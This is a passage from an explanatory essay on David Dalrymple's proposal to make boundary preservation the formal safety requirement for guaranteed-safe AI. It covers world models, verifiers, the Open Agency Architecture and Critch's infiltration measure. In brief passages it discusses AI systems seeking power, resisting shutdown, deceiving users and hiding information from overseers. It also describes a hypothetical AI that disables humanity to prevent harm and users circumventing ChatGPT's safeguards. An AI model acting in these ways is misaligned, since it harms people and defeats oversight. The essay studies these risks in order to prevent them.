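# Boundary Preservation as a Formal Safety Specification for Guaranteed-Safe AI

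## AI systems with proofs of safety, and the idea of a boundary

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee about the harm it can do. Before the system acts, a separate program checks its behaviour against an explicit model of the world and a written safety requirement, and only behaviour that passes goes ahead. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has proposed that the core of this requirement should be respect for boundaries, meaning that the system must leave intact the causal separation between a person and their surroundings.

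Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to plan the care of a patient with a tumour. The system proposes an operation, a sedative beforehand, and an earlier conversation in which a chatbot explains the risks and asks for consent. A checker has to determine whether this plan would breach anyone's body or mind. The operation cuts through the patient's skin. The sedative changes how the patient thinks without acting through anything they see or hear. The conversation does reach the patient through their eyes and ears, but a persuasive enough chatbot might leave them little real choice. The plan may also affect people it doesn't mention, such as the next patient waiting for the operating theatre. Because the plan alone doesn't settle these questions, the checker needs an account of what would happen if the hospital carried it out, and a definition of "breach" that a program can apply.

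### The three components

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the family its name and a definition. The seventeen authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, build the guarantee from three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and it produces evidence that outsiders can audit. (They do not claim the arrangement as new, and trace it back to a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.)

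The definition adds a condition for each part. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that provably converges on the right answer with more computation. The world model must cover every possible future effect that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than are possible in reality.

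The verifier checks a policy, the rule an AI system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A policy covers contingencies, such as what the system does if the patient's blood pressure drops halfway through. Formally, the specification assigns a number between zero and one to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

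Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models, level 0 means having no model, level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data, level 3 is causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is models with a formal proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics. Level 5 again uses no model, but requires the specification to hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none at level 0 to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context at level 7. A boundary requirement probably belongs at level 6, which covers comprehensive safety properties that people write by hand with substantial effort. Verifiers have eleven levels, and only the top three count as strong guarantees. At the weakest of those three, users can learn after a finite run how much of the space of situations remains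 unchecked.

The evidence can take the form of a proof certificate, a record of a proof that a small trusted program can check no matter who or what found the proof. Checking a proof is so much easier than finding one that, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it. The design can therefore use a powerful but untrusted AI system to search for proofs by any means, because the checker will reject false ones. However, the certificate shows only that the policy meets the specification under the world model, so if the world model omits the patient's allergy, a valid proof will omit it too.

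The usual alternative to a safety proof is testing. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British government-funded research programme, describes how developers put a finite set of questions to a model, sample its answers and estimate how often it behaves unsafely. Testing can reveal a problem, but developers learn rather little from finding none, since users will phrase things differently and will build the model into larger software that nobody tested. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose safeguards users circumvented within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Dalrymple instead wants a statement that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a fixed percentage.

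### Why a guarantee about outcomes needs a world model

Some safety properties can be verified without a world model. An image classifier is adversarially robust if it gives the same answer when the picture is slightly altered, and a verifier can establish this from the classifier's inputs and outputs alone. Dalrymple argues that no kind of physical safety can be verified this way. The hospital system outputs a list of instructions, but whether "ten milligrams" is harmless or fatal depends on the drug, the patient's weight and what the nurse gave an hour ago, none of which is in the output. A requirement about harm has to refer to events in the environment, and proving anything about those events requires a model of how the environment behaves.

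As an example of a specification, Dalrymple gives a limit of one in ten thousand on the probability that the AI's controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. To apply it, the verifier has to run the world model twice under the same circumstances, once with the controller and once without. Even a perfect record of events in the hospital could not replace the model, because it would cover only what happened with the controller.

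Specifications of this sort are statements about trajectories, which are sequences of world states and actions over a period. A requirement about people's bodies and minds needs to cover the trajectory as well as the end state, because a patient who is in good health a month from now may still have spent the first week under forced sedation.

The world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, which varies widely across the eight examples Dalrymple and colleagues give. For an AI that translates software from one programming language to another, the model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. For one that screens orders for synthetic DNA, it describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease. For one that designs interventions to stabilise the climate, it describes the climate. A boundary requirement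 that covers everyone an AI might affect would need one of the more detailed models, because the model has to include people.

It is also hard to assign a single probability to each outcome when people are involved. Nobody knows the chance that this particular patient will panic at the sight of the needle. A modeller using ordinary Bayesian uncertainty would pick a number anyway. Under Knightian uncertainty (named after the economist Frank Knight), the model instead holds a set of possible probabilities or behaviours, and the guarantee has to hold for every member of the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way when an accurate and intelligible model of it is unavailable. The patient may agree, refuse, or jerk an arm away at the wrong moment, and a policy passes only if the risk stays acceptable in each case. This protects against a bad guess about human psychology,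 but fewer useful policies will pass as the set gets wider.

### The Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple wrote as davidad, combined these pieces into a plan for a very powerful system. The system was meant to help end what he calls the acute risk period, the years in which an uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe, and to do so ethically and without creating worse risks.

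The plan takes its name and general structure from Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. His *The Open Agency Model* argues against giving an important task to one opaque agent that both plans and acts. It proposes instead that generative models suggest many plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen steps within budgets and deadlines. The separation is between roles, so a very capable model could still fill any of them. Dalrymple kept this separation and put formal proof at the step where critics evaluate the proposals.

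People and AI services first build the world model and the requirements together. An agenda-setting system helps human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services that davidad calls modellers then write formal descriptions of real-world data, which people review much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system tracks who has approved each piece and where reviewers have agreed to disagree. Other services, called elicitors, help people express what they want in the model's formal language. Some services in both groups look for problems. These modellers generate trajectories that the current model permits but that humans would find very surprising, which may indicate an error in the model. The elicitors generate trajectories that satisfy every stated requirement but that people would strongly disapprove of.

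A reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error against a score, then searches for a policy inside the world model. A verified simulator supplies it with pessimistic scenarios in which the current policy goes wrong. A model-checking algorithm must establish bounds on how well the policy meets the requirements across everything the world model allows. AI heuristics may speed up this check, but the design prevents them from changing its result. A bargaining procedure selects a policy according to how well each option serves each human stakeholder. The stakeholders then compare the selected policy with the course the world is already on and decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.

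The policy then runs for a limited time. At the top level, it works in abstract terms and delegates detailed tasks to narrower policies with much shorter time limits. For the top level, davidad has in mind "some number of decades", which he presents as a balance between the harm of locking in certain arrangements for that period and the time researchers may need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment.

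The plan rests on four hypotheses:

- Scientific sufficiency: it is feasible to train a world model that predicts the critical dynamics well enough to end the acute risk period, and that people understand as well as they understand existing science.
- Deontic sufficiency: a short, human-understandable list of prohibitions would make existential safety (humanity's survival, roughly) very likely, and an AI system could feasibly satisfy it.
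- Model-checking feasibility: it could become feasible, soon enough to matter, to train policies whose behaviour a formally verified checker can bound with high confidence.
- Time-bounded optimisation: developers can put time limits into reinforcement learning such that highly capable agents avoid locking in the future.

Davidad was "pretty confident" of the fourth and thought all of them quite plausible. He also argued that if any one failed, people would notice before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is easy to accept for the world model and the proofs, since a team will know if it cannot build the model or find a proof, although a subtly wrong model is a harder case. The argument is less convincing for deontic sufficiency, because a list of prohibitions with a gap in it still produces valid proofs. The plan's main defence against such a gap is that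 the elicitors, or the people reading their output, happen to find it first.

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the post saying that his thesis for Safeguarded AI had largely superseded it. He launched that programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as a proper name, though he still considers the programme an example of an open agency architecture. The 2024 thesis keeps the same order of work, and proposes that roughly human-level AI systems help write the models and specifications while potentially far more capable ones search for proofs. Its planned demonstrations were in balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and optimising clinical trials, which are more modest goals than ending the acute risk period. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann explains that the programme has since moved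 towards verification tools and cybersecurity.

### What a boundary is

Davidad's optimism about deontic sufficiency came largely from work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on defining boundaries mathematically. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* reproduces Critch's informal explanation, in which a boundary is the approximate causal separation of regions in a physical or an abstract space. Critch's examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. In each case, most of what happens on one side affects the other only through what lies between them. The separation is approximate because some things still cross the boundary. Skin lets heat through, for example, and a firewall must let some traffic through to be useful.

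Critch warns that by "boundary" he means more than an arbitrary constraint or a social norm. If someone "sets a boundary" by asking colleagues not to phone after nine, that boundary would disappear if everyone forgot the request, whereas skin would still separate the body from the room. (Chris Lakin often says "membrane" to avoid this confusion.) Fences and national borders are less clear-cut, since they work partly because people respect them. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024) commented that property and municipalities may have several possible boundaries, and that law or custom picks one.

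Dalrymple is mainly interested in the boundaries around human beings, and to some degree in those around animals, plants and institutions. In the exchange with Lakin, he says his ultimate goal is formal injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation.

To use the idea, a program first has to locate the boundaries in a world model, and the two men agree that Markov blankets are a promising way to do so. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. For example, someone who knew everything happening at the patient's skin, eyes, ears and other points of contact with the room would learn nothing more about the inside of the patient by studying the rest of the hospital. This is only roughly true of a real body, and a good part of the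 mathematical work is figuring out how to handle the approximation.

A boundary violation is an influence on the inside of a system that bypasses its normal channels of perception and action. The chatbot's explanation reaches the patient through hearing and sight, so it is not a violation under this definition, even if it is slanted. The injected sedative and the blade are both violations. A checker that tested only for boundary violations would therefore reject an operation that the patient wants and needs. Dalrymple raises almost exactly this case, a surgeon cutting out a tumour with the patient's consent. He thinks the solution may be what Critch calls boundary protocols, which would let people agree to have their boundaries crossed, but in 2024 he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

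### Four positions on the proposal

Dalrymple thinks boundaries should be at the core of the requirement, though he agrees that some things, such as clean air and clean water, would need their own clauses. An AI system could satisfy such a requirement without valuing people as ends in themselves. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* also makes this point.

Some critics think boundary preservation is the wrong requirement. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* contains the objection that no finite set of prohibitions would ensure existential safety, and that an AI could avoid interfering with people's boundaries and still lead humanity into a dystopia.

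One can also seek proofs of narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend several as early targets, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, neither of which requires a definition of a person.

The most sceptical position is that no safety requirement can be guaranteed in the real world, either because the world is too complicated to model accurately enough or because nobody will be able to find the proofs.

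## The case for boundary preservation as the safety requirement

The case begins with the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which Dalrymple stated more precisely than the summary above. The hypothesis concerns features that give any finite trajectory in the world model a score in the interval (−∞, 0]. For example, one feature might score how badly a plan breaches the patient's skin, with zero for no breach and lower scores for worse ones. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of such features that people can understand and that meets two conditions. First, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable if all the scores are near zero. Second, bringing all the scores to zero is feasible, with high probability, using scientifically accessible technology.

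Either condition is easy to meet alone. An empty list is feasible but protects nobody. A ban on affecting any human in any way would rule out most of the harm an AI could do, along with nearly everything useful. Dalrymple conjectures that a list between these extremes can meet both conditions and still be short enough to read. He gives no numbers for "near" or "high".

A footnote makes the hypothesis more demanding than a rule that the AI must not hurt anyone. At first, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, the scores would count only the difference its own actions make. This implies that they would later count everything that happens, including what people do to each other. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie report that he expected boundary preservation to work against deaths from violence and pandemics, where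 a bullet or virus enters the body from outside.

### Between an ideal morality and survival

Dalrymple thinks a property based on boundaries could fill the middle place in a chain of implications:

everything an idealised human morality would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

His own wording for the left end refers to "CEV", or coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and had time to work out their differences. Q is a property of trajectories. The first arrow means that any trajectory that satisfies all the principles of that ideal morality also satisfies Q. The second means that if a trajectory satisfies Q, not everyone dies.

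Dalrymple sees a "vast moral gulf" between the two ends, and Q can lie anywhere inside it, so the people writing the requirement don't have to locate either end exactly. They might disagree about whether Q should forbid an AI to read private letters, but either version would be acceptable as long as it keeps people alive and doesn't forbid anything the ideal morality demands.

The left arrow is still harder to satisfy than it looks. If an ideal morality would endorse surgery to remove a consenting patient's tumour, then a flat ban on cutting skin is not a Q, because a morally perfect trajectory would violate it. The requirement therefore has to account for consent. But it is acceptable for a temporary requirement to be too strict, because if the left arrow fails, the requirement forbids some good things while it is in force, whereas if the right arrow fails, everyone may die.

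Nonfatality is also a weaker condition than the existential safety the hypothesis needs. An AI that kept all of humanity alive under permanent sedation would not have killed everyone, but few people would call the result existential safety. Dalrymple seems aware of this. In a December 2022 remark reproduced in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he describes boundaries as a way to specify a core safety property that would imply "(at least) nonfatality".

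Kolly and Segerie pass on an analogy of his. Someone who understands nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels. The limit works for a string quartet and for a genre nobody has invented yet, and applying it doesn't require deciding which music is good. It also rules out most rock concerts, so it fails the left arrow, but it still protects hearing. The analogy leaves out how people came to trust the number. Researchers could compare the hearing of workers in loud and quiet factories, but there is no such record of how much boundary violation a civilisation can absorb, so it is hard to say how near to zero is near enough.

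### Prohibitions instead of a theory of the good

The most direct reason to expect Q to be easier to specify than human values is that it consists mostly of things not to do. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple proposes to "de-pessimize", meaning to specify the absence of a catastrophe and leave the question of what is best for later. Humanity would gain time to work on that harder problem and could experiment at less risk in the meantime. *Safety First*, a short essay built largely from his statements, claims that avoiding actively terrible outcomes is separable from getting everything people want. Dalrymple endorsed it in a comment. He has also compared the approach to the history of law, in which increasingly formal bright lines around definitely bad conduct greatly reduced it without any agreement on the good life.

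D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, agrees that safety and morality are separate properties and that safety should come first where the risk is catastrophic. One of his reasons is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction. He doubts, however, that adding prohibitions is a simple way to get safety. A rule against any act with a nonzero chance of serious harm forbids practically every act. A rule that permits acts above some threshold of safety avoids this problem, but it gives no guidance when every option falls below the threshold, and an AI would need guidance if it had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

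Dalrymple's design handles part of this. It uses thresholds, and since the features can take any negative value, they could in principle rank the forbidden options. If no policy meets the thresholds, people don't deploy one. That works when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is in a hospital that still has its doctors. It is less reassuring in the situation Dalrymple had in mind in 2022, where the system is supposed to protect the world from other people's AI.

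D'Alessandro also shows how a rule against harm can lead an AI to harm the people the rule is meant to protect. Many moral theories hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Creating a person brings about both pains and pleasures, and the pleasures may not outweigh the pains by the large margin these theories require. A capable AI that followed this reasoning, and expected people to use it to create astronomical numbers of new minds, might decide to stop them by disabling everyone alive today. A boundary requirement looks better here than a general rule against harm. A person has no boundary before they exist, so creating them doesn't violate one, whereas killing or forcibly sterilising everyone alive would violate billions. This advantage depends on the requirement limiting violations at every step, because a system that minimised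 the total over time could still commit some violations now to prevent more later.

### A requirement that a system can fully satisfy

Human values have no obvious maximum. An AI told to make people happier can always look for a little more happiness, and more resources and control will nearly always help. If the score cannot go above zero, however, a policy that reaches zero cannot score any higher.

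*A list of core AI safety problems* explains that scoring an AI only on whether a catastrophe occurs does not fully remove its incentive to seek power. In an uncertain world, the AI can always make the good outcome slightly more probable by gaining more power, so a system that maximises that probability still has a reason to do so. Dalrymple proposes capping the credit at a reasonable probability, such as 98 percent. A policy that reaches the cap gets no further credit for guarding against ever less likely mishaps. But when the catastrophe is extinction, people will want a cap much higher than 98 percent, and raising it restores some of the incentive to take control.

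The easiest plan to find might still involve too much power, so Dalrymple adds a penalty for moving the world away from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. But an AI could reduce this penalty by forcing events to follow the forecast. Knightian uncertainty is meant to prevent this. If the world model leaves human decisions largely open, there is no single forecast to enforce, and Dalrymple expects that the AI would best limit the worst-case divergence by leaving people alone.

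Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked in reply how Dalrymple would define the divergence. Nearly anything a useful AI does will indirectly affect everybody's future, so the measure has to tolerate those effects while still penalising interference. Boundaries are a possible answer because they would let the measure ignore most changes in the world and count only those that cross a person's boundary. The cap and the penalty therefore depend on the definition of a boundary, but they don't make that definition any easier to write. A policy that reaches zero through a gap in the definition scores just as well as one that reaches it by leaving people's boundaries intact.

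### Causes, changing concepts and disagreement

Critch points out that observers can often agree on where a boundary is, without agreeing about what anyone wants, by measuring how much information variables on one side carry about variables on the other. For example, whether a sedative reached a patient's brain without passing through her senses is a question about chemistry, but an outsider can only infer from what she says and does whether she would want it.

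This is a claim about measurement, and it doesn't settle which boundaries count.

A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* raised two questions that can't be answered with physics: when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, and how much alcohol one person can serve another before it becomes a violation. Dalrymple concedes in *A list of core AI safety problems* that the absence of a catastrophe is "still hard to specify and will take a lot of effort". He thinks the main difficulty is then connecting high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI can act. He regards this as an improvement because scientific explanations tend to be compact and physical laws will hold even after powerful AI has greatly changed the world. He also hopes that roughly human-level AI systems can do much of the work.

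A more speculative reason is the hope that boundaries, as patterns of causal separation, could still be found however an AI's concepts change. A system that learns may stop using concepts such as "happiness" or even "person", and a requirement written in those terms would then refer to nothing. In a December 2022 remark included in the compilation, Dalrymple was excited about boundaries as something to check policies against even under "alien and shifting predictive ontologies", meaning sets of concepts that are foreign to people and keep changing. Critch likewise believes that some principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over between species and between scales of organisation.

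This remains a conjecture, and Dalrymple's later plans rely on it less. In 2024 he told Lakin that he mainly intends people to take part in building the world model's concepts, and that identifying the entities with boundaries could be a layer of interpretation on top. If people choose the concepts and keep them fixed while the verifier works, the requirement doesn't need to remain valid under a change of concepts.

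Boundary preservation may also appeal to people who disagree about nearly everything else. A monk and a stockbroker have different ideas of a good life, but neither wants a machine to drug them into adopting the other's. The alternative is to align AI with human preferences, but those preferences may not be good. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, such alignment could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

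But people who agree in principle may still disagree on details. Kolly and Segerie expect stakeholders' requirements to conflict most of the time, which is why the Open Agency Architecture includes a bargaining procedure. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2023 list worried that a few fanatics who want heretics to suffer could distort the bargain, since everyone else would make large concessions to avoid the worst outcomes. Protecting people's bodies would help most as a fixed condition of the bargain rather than something to trade, but then somebody has to impose it on those who object.

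### What Dalrymple and Critch each want

Dalrymple's three intended injunctions, against harm, disrespect for autonomy and exclusion from cooperation, follow the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. Cullity treats the three concepts in the title as separate foundations of morality. Boundaries apply most clearly to harm and autonomy. For cooperation, Dalrymple suggested in his exchange with Lakin that an AI could use boundaries to identify the human beings in its world model, and then define a cooperative game with them as players. The AI would have to treat them as players even if it could predict them well enough to see them as background characters in a video game. Dalrymple added that he hadn't thought much about this idea.

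In January 2023 Dalrymple called defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings his current favourite among the possible targets for AI. He found it "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" as human values, according to the compilation. He also preferred it to corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it or switch it off, which he considered "anti-natural" and "buck-passing". The usual argument that corrigibility is anti-natural is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent a shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. He presumably called it buck-passing because an obedient system leaves its operators to work out what is safe. A boundary requirement at least proposes an answer to that question. Dalrymple also replaces the shutdown button with a timer.

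Critch has the broader aim of treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and he avoids saying that humans "prefer" others to respect a boundary. He thinks boundaries probably divide the world more naturally than preferences or utility functions do, at least for the purpose of a good working relationship between humanity and AI. He uses them to reinterpret problems ranging from how to confine an AI to how an agent should reason when a copy of it faces the same decision.

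This leads Critch to care as much about opening boundaries as about defending them. In one of his examples, an electrician invited into a customer's home may change the wiring but may not use a broken thermostat to send messages from the customer's email account, because the customer has opened one boundary for one purpose. People also open themselves to others when they let a friend change their mind, which Critch regards as part of how they cooperate. Dalrymple wants a property that a verifier can check, so he only needs to know which crossings to forbid, while Critch wants to know how crossings ought to work. Dalrymple said in 2024 that Critch's full vision would be "strictly superior" to his own if it worked out.

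### A stopgap with additions

Dalrymple has never proposed boundary preservation as a permanent solution. Kolly and Segerie describe him as optimistic about finding requirements that ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone discovers a better solution, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. The 2022 plan nevertheless allowed its top-level policy to run for some number of decades. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example of a time limit for that policy, which better fits a requirement meant to ensure safety for a few weeks. But even if people renew the policy every week for thirty years, it will still depend on the same list all that time unless they improve it.

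The extra clauses for things such as clean water, which Dalrymple's 2023 proposal calls "bounded constructive tasks", add positive entries to the list. In an earlier discussion, he mentioned a minimum of good things, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living. Clean water is a fairly safe addition because public health authorities already have standards for it. A standard of living is harder to define without deciding what matters in a life. The more of these clauses the requirement needs, the weaker the claim that it avoids the problem of human values.

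### Language models that already know what people value

Another objection is that specifying values has become much easier, so there is little point in avoiding it. A commenter on *Safety First* argues that any transformative AI built soon will almost certainly contain a language model, and that language models have been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people like and dislike. Anyone who could control such a system well enough to stop it killing everyone could presumably also instruct it not to do anything its language model rates as a bad idea, at least without checking first. The commenter agrees that survival is the simpler goal, and guesses that a zoo's manual on how not to kill its orangutans runs to a few hundred pages at most. But that brevity matters only if the safety method can't handle more, which may be true of a mathematical framework but isn't true of a language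 model, which can take in terabytes.

The commenter admits that a language model's verdict probably wouldn't hold up on its own if a powerful system searched hard for plans that the model wrongly approves. The standard reply, which appears in the online discussion *alignment is not that hard*, is also that the issue is whether an AI cares about human morality, not whether it understands it. Dalrymple's original design has the further advantage that people can read a short formal requirement and argue about it, while a proof that a language model would approve of a plan is only as good as the model's judgement in situations nobody has tried. That advantage shrinks if the requirement turns out to be long.

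Dalrymple has since come much closer to the rival view. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a conversation with Gabriel Alfour, he says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, leading language models grasped what it means to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. He concludes that alignment is much easier than he had thought. Alfour replies that neither humans nor language models have discovered any such concept of good. He finds that the models contradict themselves on moral questions depending on the prompt and regularly lie to him. Dalrymple concedes that they often deceive their users, but compares them to a calculus student who has understood differentiation and still makes mistakes in an exam.

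*LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, another dialogue from January 2026, between Vals and Dalrymple (davidad), discusses how people should convey values to such systems. Dalrymple now considers natural language the most effective way to do this, and prefers it to directly written reward specifications. He keeps part of the older idea, because he believes independent minds would come to agree on principles that value non-coercion. Vendrov, who thinks Dalrymple understands existential risk from AI better than almost anyone, found these recent writings strange and under-discussed.

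In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for the redirected programme's first demonstration. That demonstration would need no account of human boundaries. By July 2026 he had left his post as programme director, and he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that he no longer believed the political premise of his work from 2022 to 2025, which was that all the major developers would agree to use AI only in a safe way. He put the probability of doom below 5 percent, largely because he thinks many AI systems will be wise enough to cooperate against the bad ones. His evidence for their wisdom comes from long conversations with them, and he described it as so empirical that he can't transfer it to anyone else.

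He still thinks the technical side is feasible for narrow applications if people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard. He would have a confined superintelligence solve only problems with a single correct answer, so that it can't hide anything in its choice of answer, and he estimates that such tasks generate 5 to 12 percent of GDP. A requirement covering everyone on the planet is much more ambitious, and people would first have to agree on a definition of a boundary and be able to audit it.

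## How a boundary would be defined inside a world model

Critch's definition is the most developed, and Dalrymple credits him with the mathematics. Critch divides the world into a living system, its boundary and everything else, and measures how much of the outside gets in without passing through the boundary. Dalrymple instead looks at how badly a simplified model of a person predicts what happens to them.

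### Four parts of the world

Critch represents the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. The state at time t contains every detail of the world, and he splits it into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the living system, which for the hospital patient means her organs and brain activity. The environment, E, is everything outside her. The boundary between them has an active part, A, which the viscera mostly control, such as her speech and movements, and a passive part, P, which the environment mostly controls, such as the light on her retinas. The four parts must cover everything in the world without overlapping.

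Garrabrant doubted that the boundary divides so neatly, since both sides or neither may seem to control some of its features. If a nurse holds the patient's hand, for example, both of them partly control its position. Critch suggested measuring each side's share of control with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, and assigning the feature to A or P accordingly.

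The boundary separates V from E because certain arrows of influence are missing. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language summary of Critch's definition, illustrates this with a light shining into someone's eyes. The light activates the eyes, which send information to the brain, but no arrow runs directly from the light to the brain. In the other direction, a person affects the room through what they say and do. An arrow directly from their thoughts to the room would mean that someone could read their mind.

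Since real boundaries leak, Critch measures how far a system departs from this ideal diagram.

### Infiltration

Infiltration is information that reaches the inside of a system from its environment without passing through its boundary variables. Critch defines it as

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Mut is conditional mutual information. Here it measures how much the state of the environment would help someone who already knew V, A and P predict the patient's next inner state and actions. Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number by taking their average, discounted average or maximum. The choice matters because an hour of forced sedation almost disappears in an average over ten years but not in a maximum. The world model has to supply φ, a probability distribution over histories of the world.

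Exfiltration is the corresponding leak from the inside out. It concerns privacy and is defined as Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ). If both quantities are zero, the separation is perfect.

Ordinary perception adds nothing to infiltration. When the chatbot explains the risks of the operation, its words change P first and the patient's thoughts one step later. An observer who knows exactly what she is hearing can't predict her next thought any better by also looking at the chatbot. A sedative drip does add to infiltration, because knowing its contents would help the observer predict her next thought even if they already knew everything she could see and hear.

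Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going. The system's decision rule takes V, A and P at one moment and gives probabilities for V and A at the next. Since the rule never uses E directly, it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

He uses decision rules to distinguish a crossing from a violation. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working and Bailey decides to open up as well, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* drops this distinction and defines a violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. This definition is easier to compute, but it does not account for consent.

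### Variables instead of places

The result also depends on what P includes. Physical influences travel through neighbouring regions, so a bullet has to pass through the skin before it reaches the heart. If P included the full physical state of the skin, then with short enough time steps the bullet would change P first and V afterwards, just as the chatbot's words do, and its effect on the heart would add no infiltration. For the bullet to count as infiltration, P has to contain only what the skin and senses normally carry.

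Dalrymple's version builds this restriction in. In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he explains that a boundary partitions a causal graphical model, which is a set of variables connected by arrows of influence, rather than physical space. This model is an abstraction of a more detailed physical one. An abstraction keeps only chosen variables, so it can include what the patient hears and leave out the position of each skin cell. It also has "operating conditions", his term for the range of boundary states within which it is supposed to hold. A sound loud enough to injure the patient would fall outside that range.

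In one of Dalrymple's examples, someone encases a house in concrete while a person is inside. Nothing touches the person, but he thinks this would probably violate their boundary. The usual abstract model of where people are assumes that they can walk to a nearby street, and the concrete makes that assumption false. If the person is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete adds no further error to the model and therefore no further violation.

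### Violation as prediction error

To apply Dalrymple's definition to the patient, a checker would compare two abstract models of her that use the same variables. The first has no arrows across her boundary, and the second is the best model when any such arrows are allowed. The checker would use the detailed physical model to predict what would happen with and without the AI's action. The action violates the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's.

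Comparing the two models removes any unpredictability that has nothing to do with the boundary. If the chatbot asks the patient a question to which she has no settled answer, her reply may be close to random. But the model with crossing arrows can't predict it any better than the other model, so the gap between them doesn't grow.

The definition may also help explain why a virus entering a cell counts as a violation when a nutrient entering does not, a puzzle raised by another commenter. Viruses often don't pierce the cell's membrane, since the cell lets them in much as it lets in nutrients. Prediction error may distinguish the two, because a model of a healthy cell predicts what the cell will do with sugar, but not that it will start making viruses.

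### How the two definitions relate

Critch's and Dalrymple's measures differ by a single term if both use the same variables, look one step ahead and score models by logarithmic loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes the most. In the notation used here, S is (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ), X is (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) and E is Eₜ.

The best model with crossing arrows can use both S and E. Its average loss is the conditional entropy H(X | S, E), which is the uncertainty about X that remains once S and E are known. A model r without crossing arrows can use only S, and its average loss is H(X | S) + D. The term D is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra cost of using r's probabilities in place of the true probabilities given S. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

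extra error = H(X | S) − H(X | S, E) + D = Mut(X ; E | S) + D

The mutual information is Critch's infiltration for one time step. If the modellers refit r to the new situation, D is zero and the extra error equals infiltration. If they fixed r beforehand, D is positive unless r happens to match the true probabilities, so the extra error is usually larger. (Critch's own text comes close to this. One of his suggested measures of how badly a decision rule describes a system is the average divergence between the system's true behaviour and the rule, which works out to the same total.)

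Dalrymple doesn't say whether the modellers should refit. His examples refer to what is typical for human beings, which suggests a model fixed beforehand.

### An example with single bits

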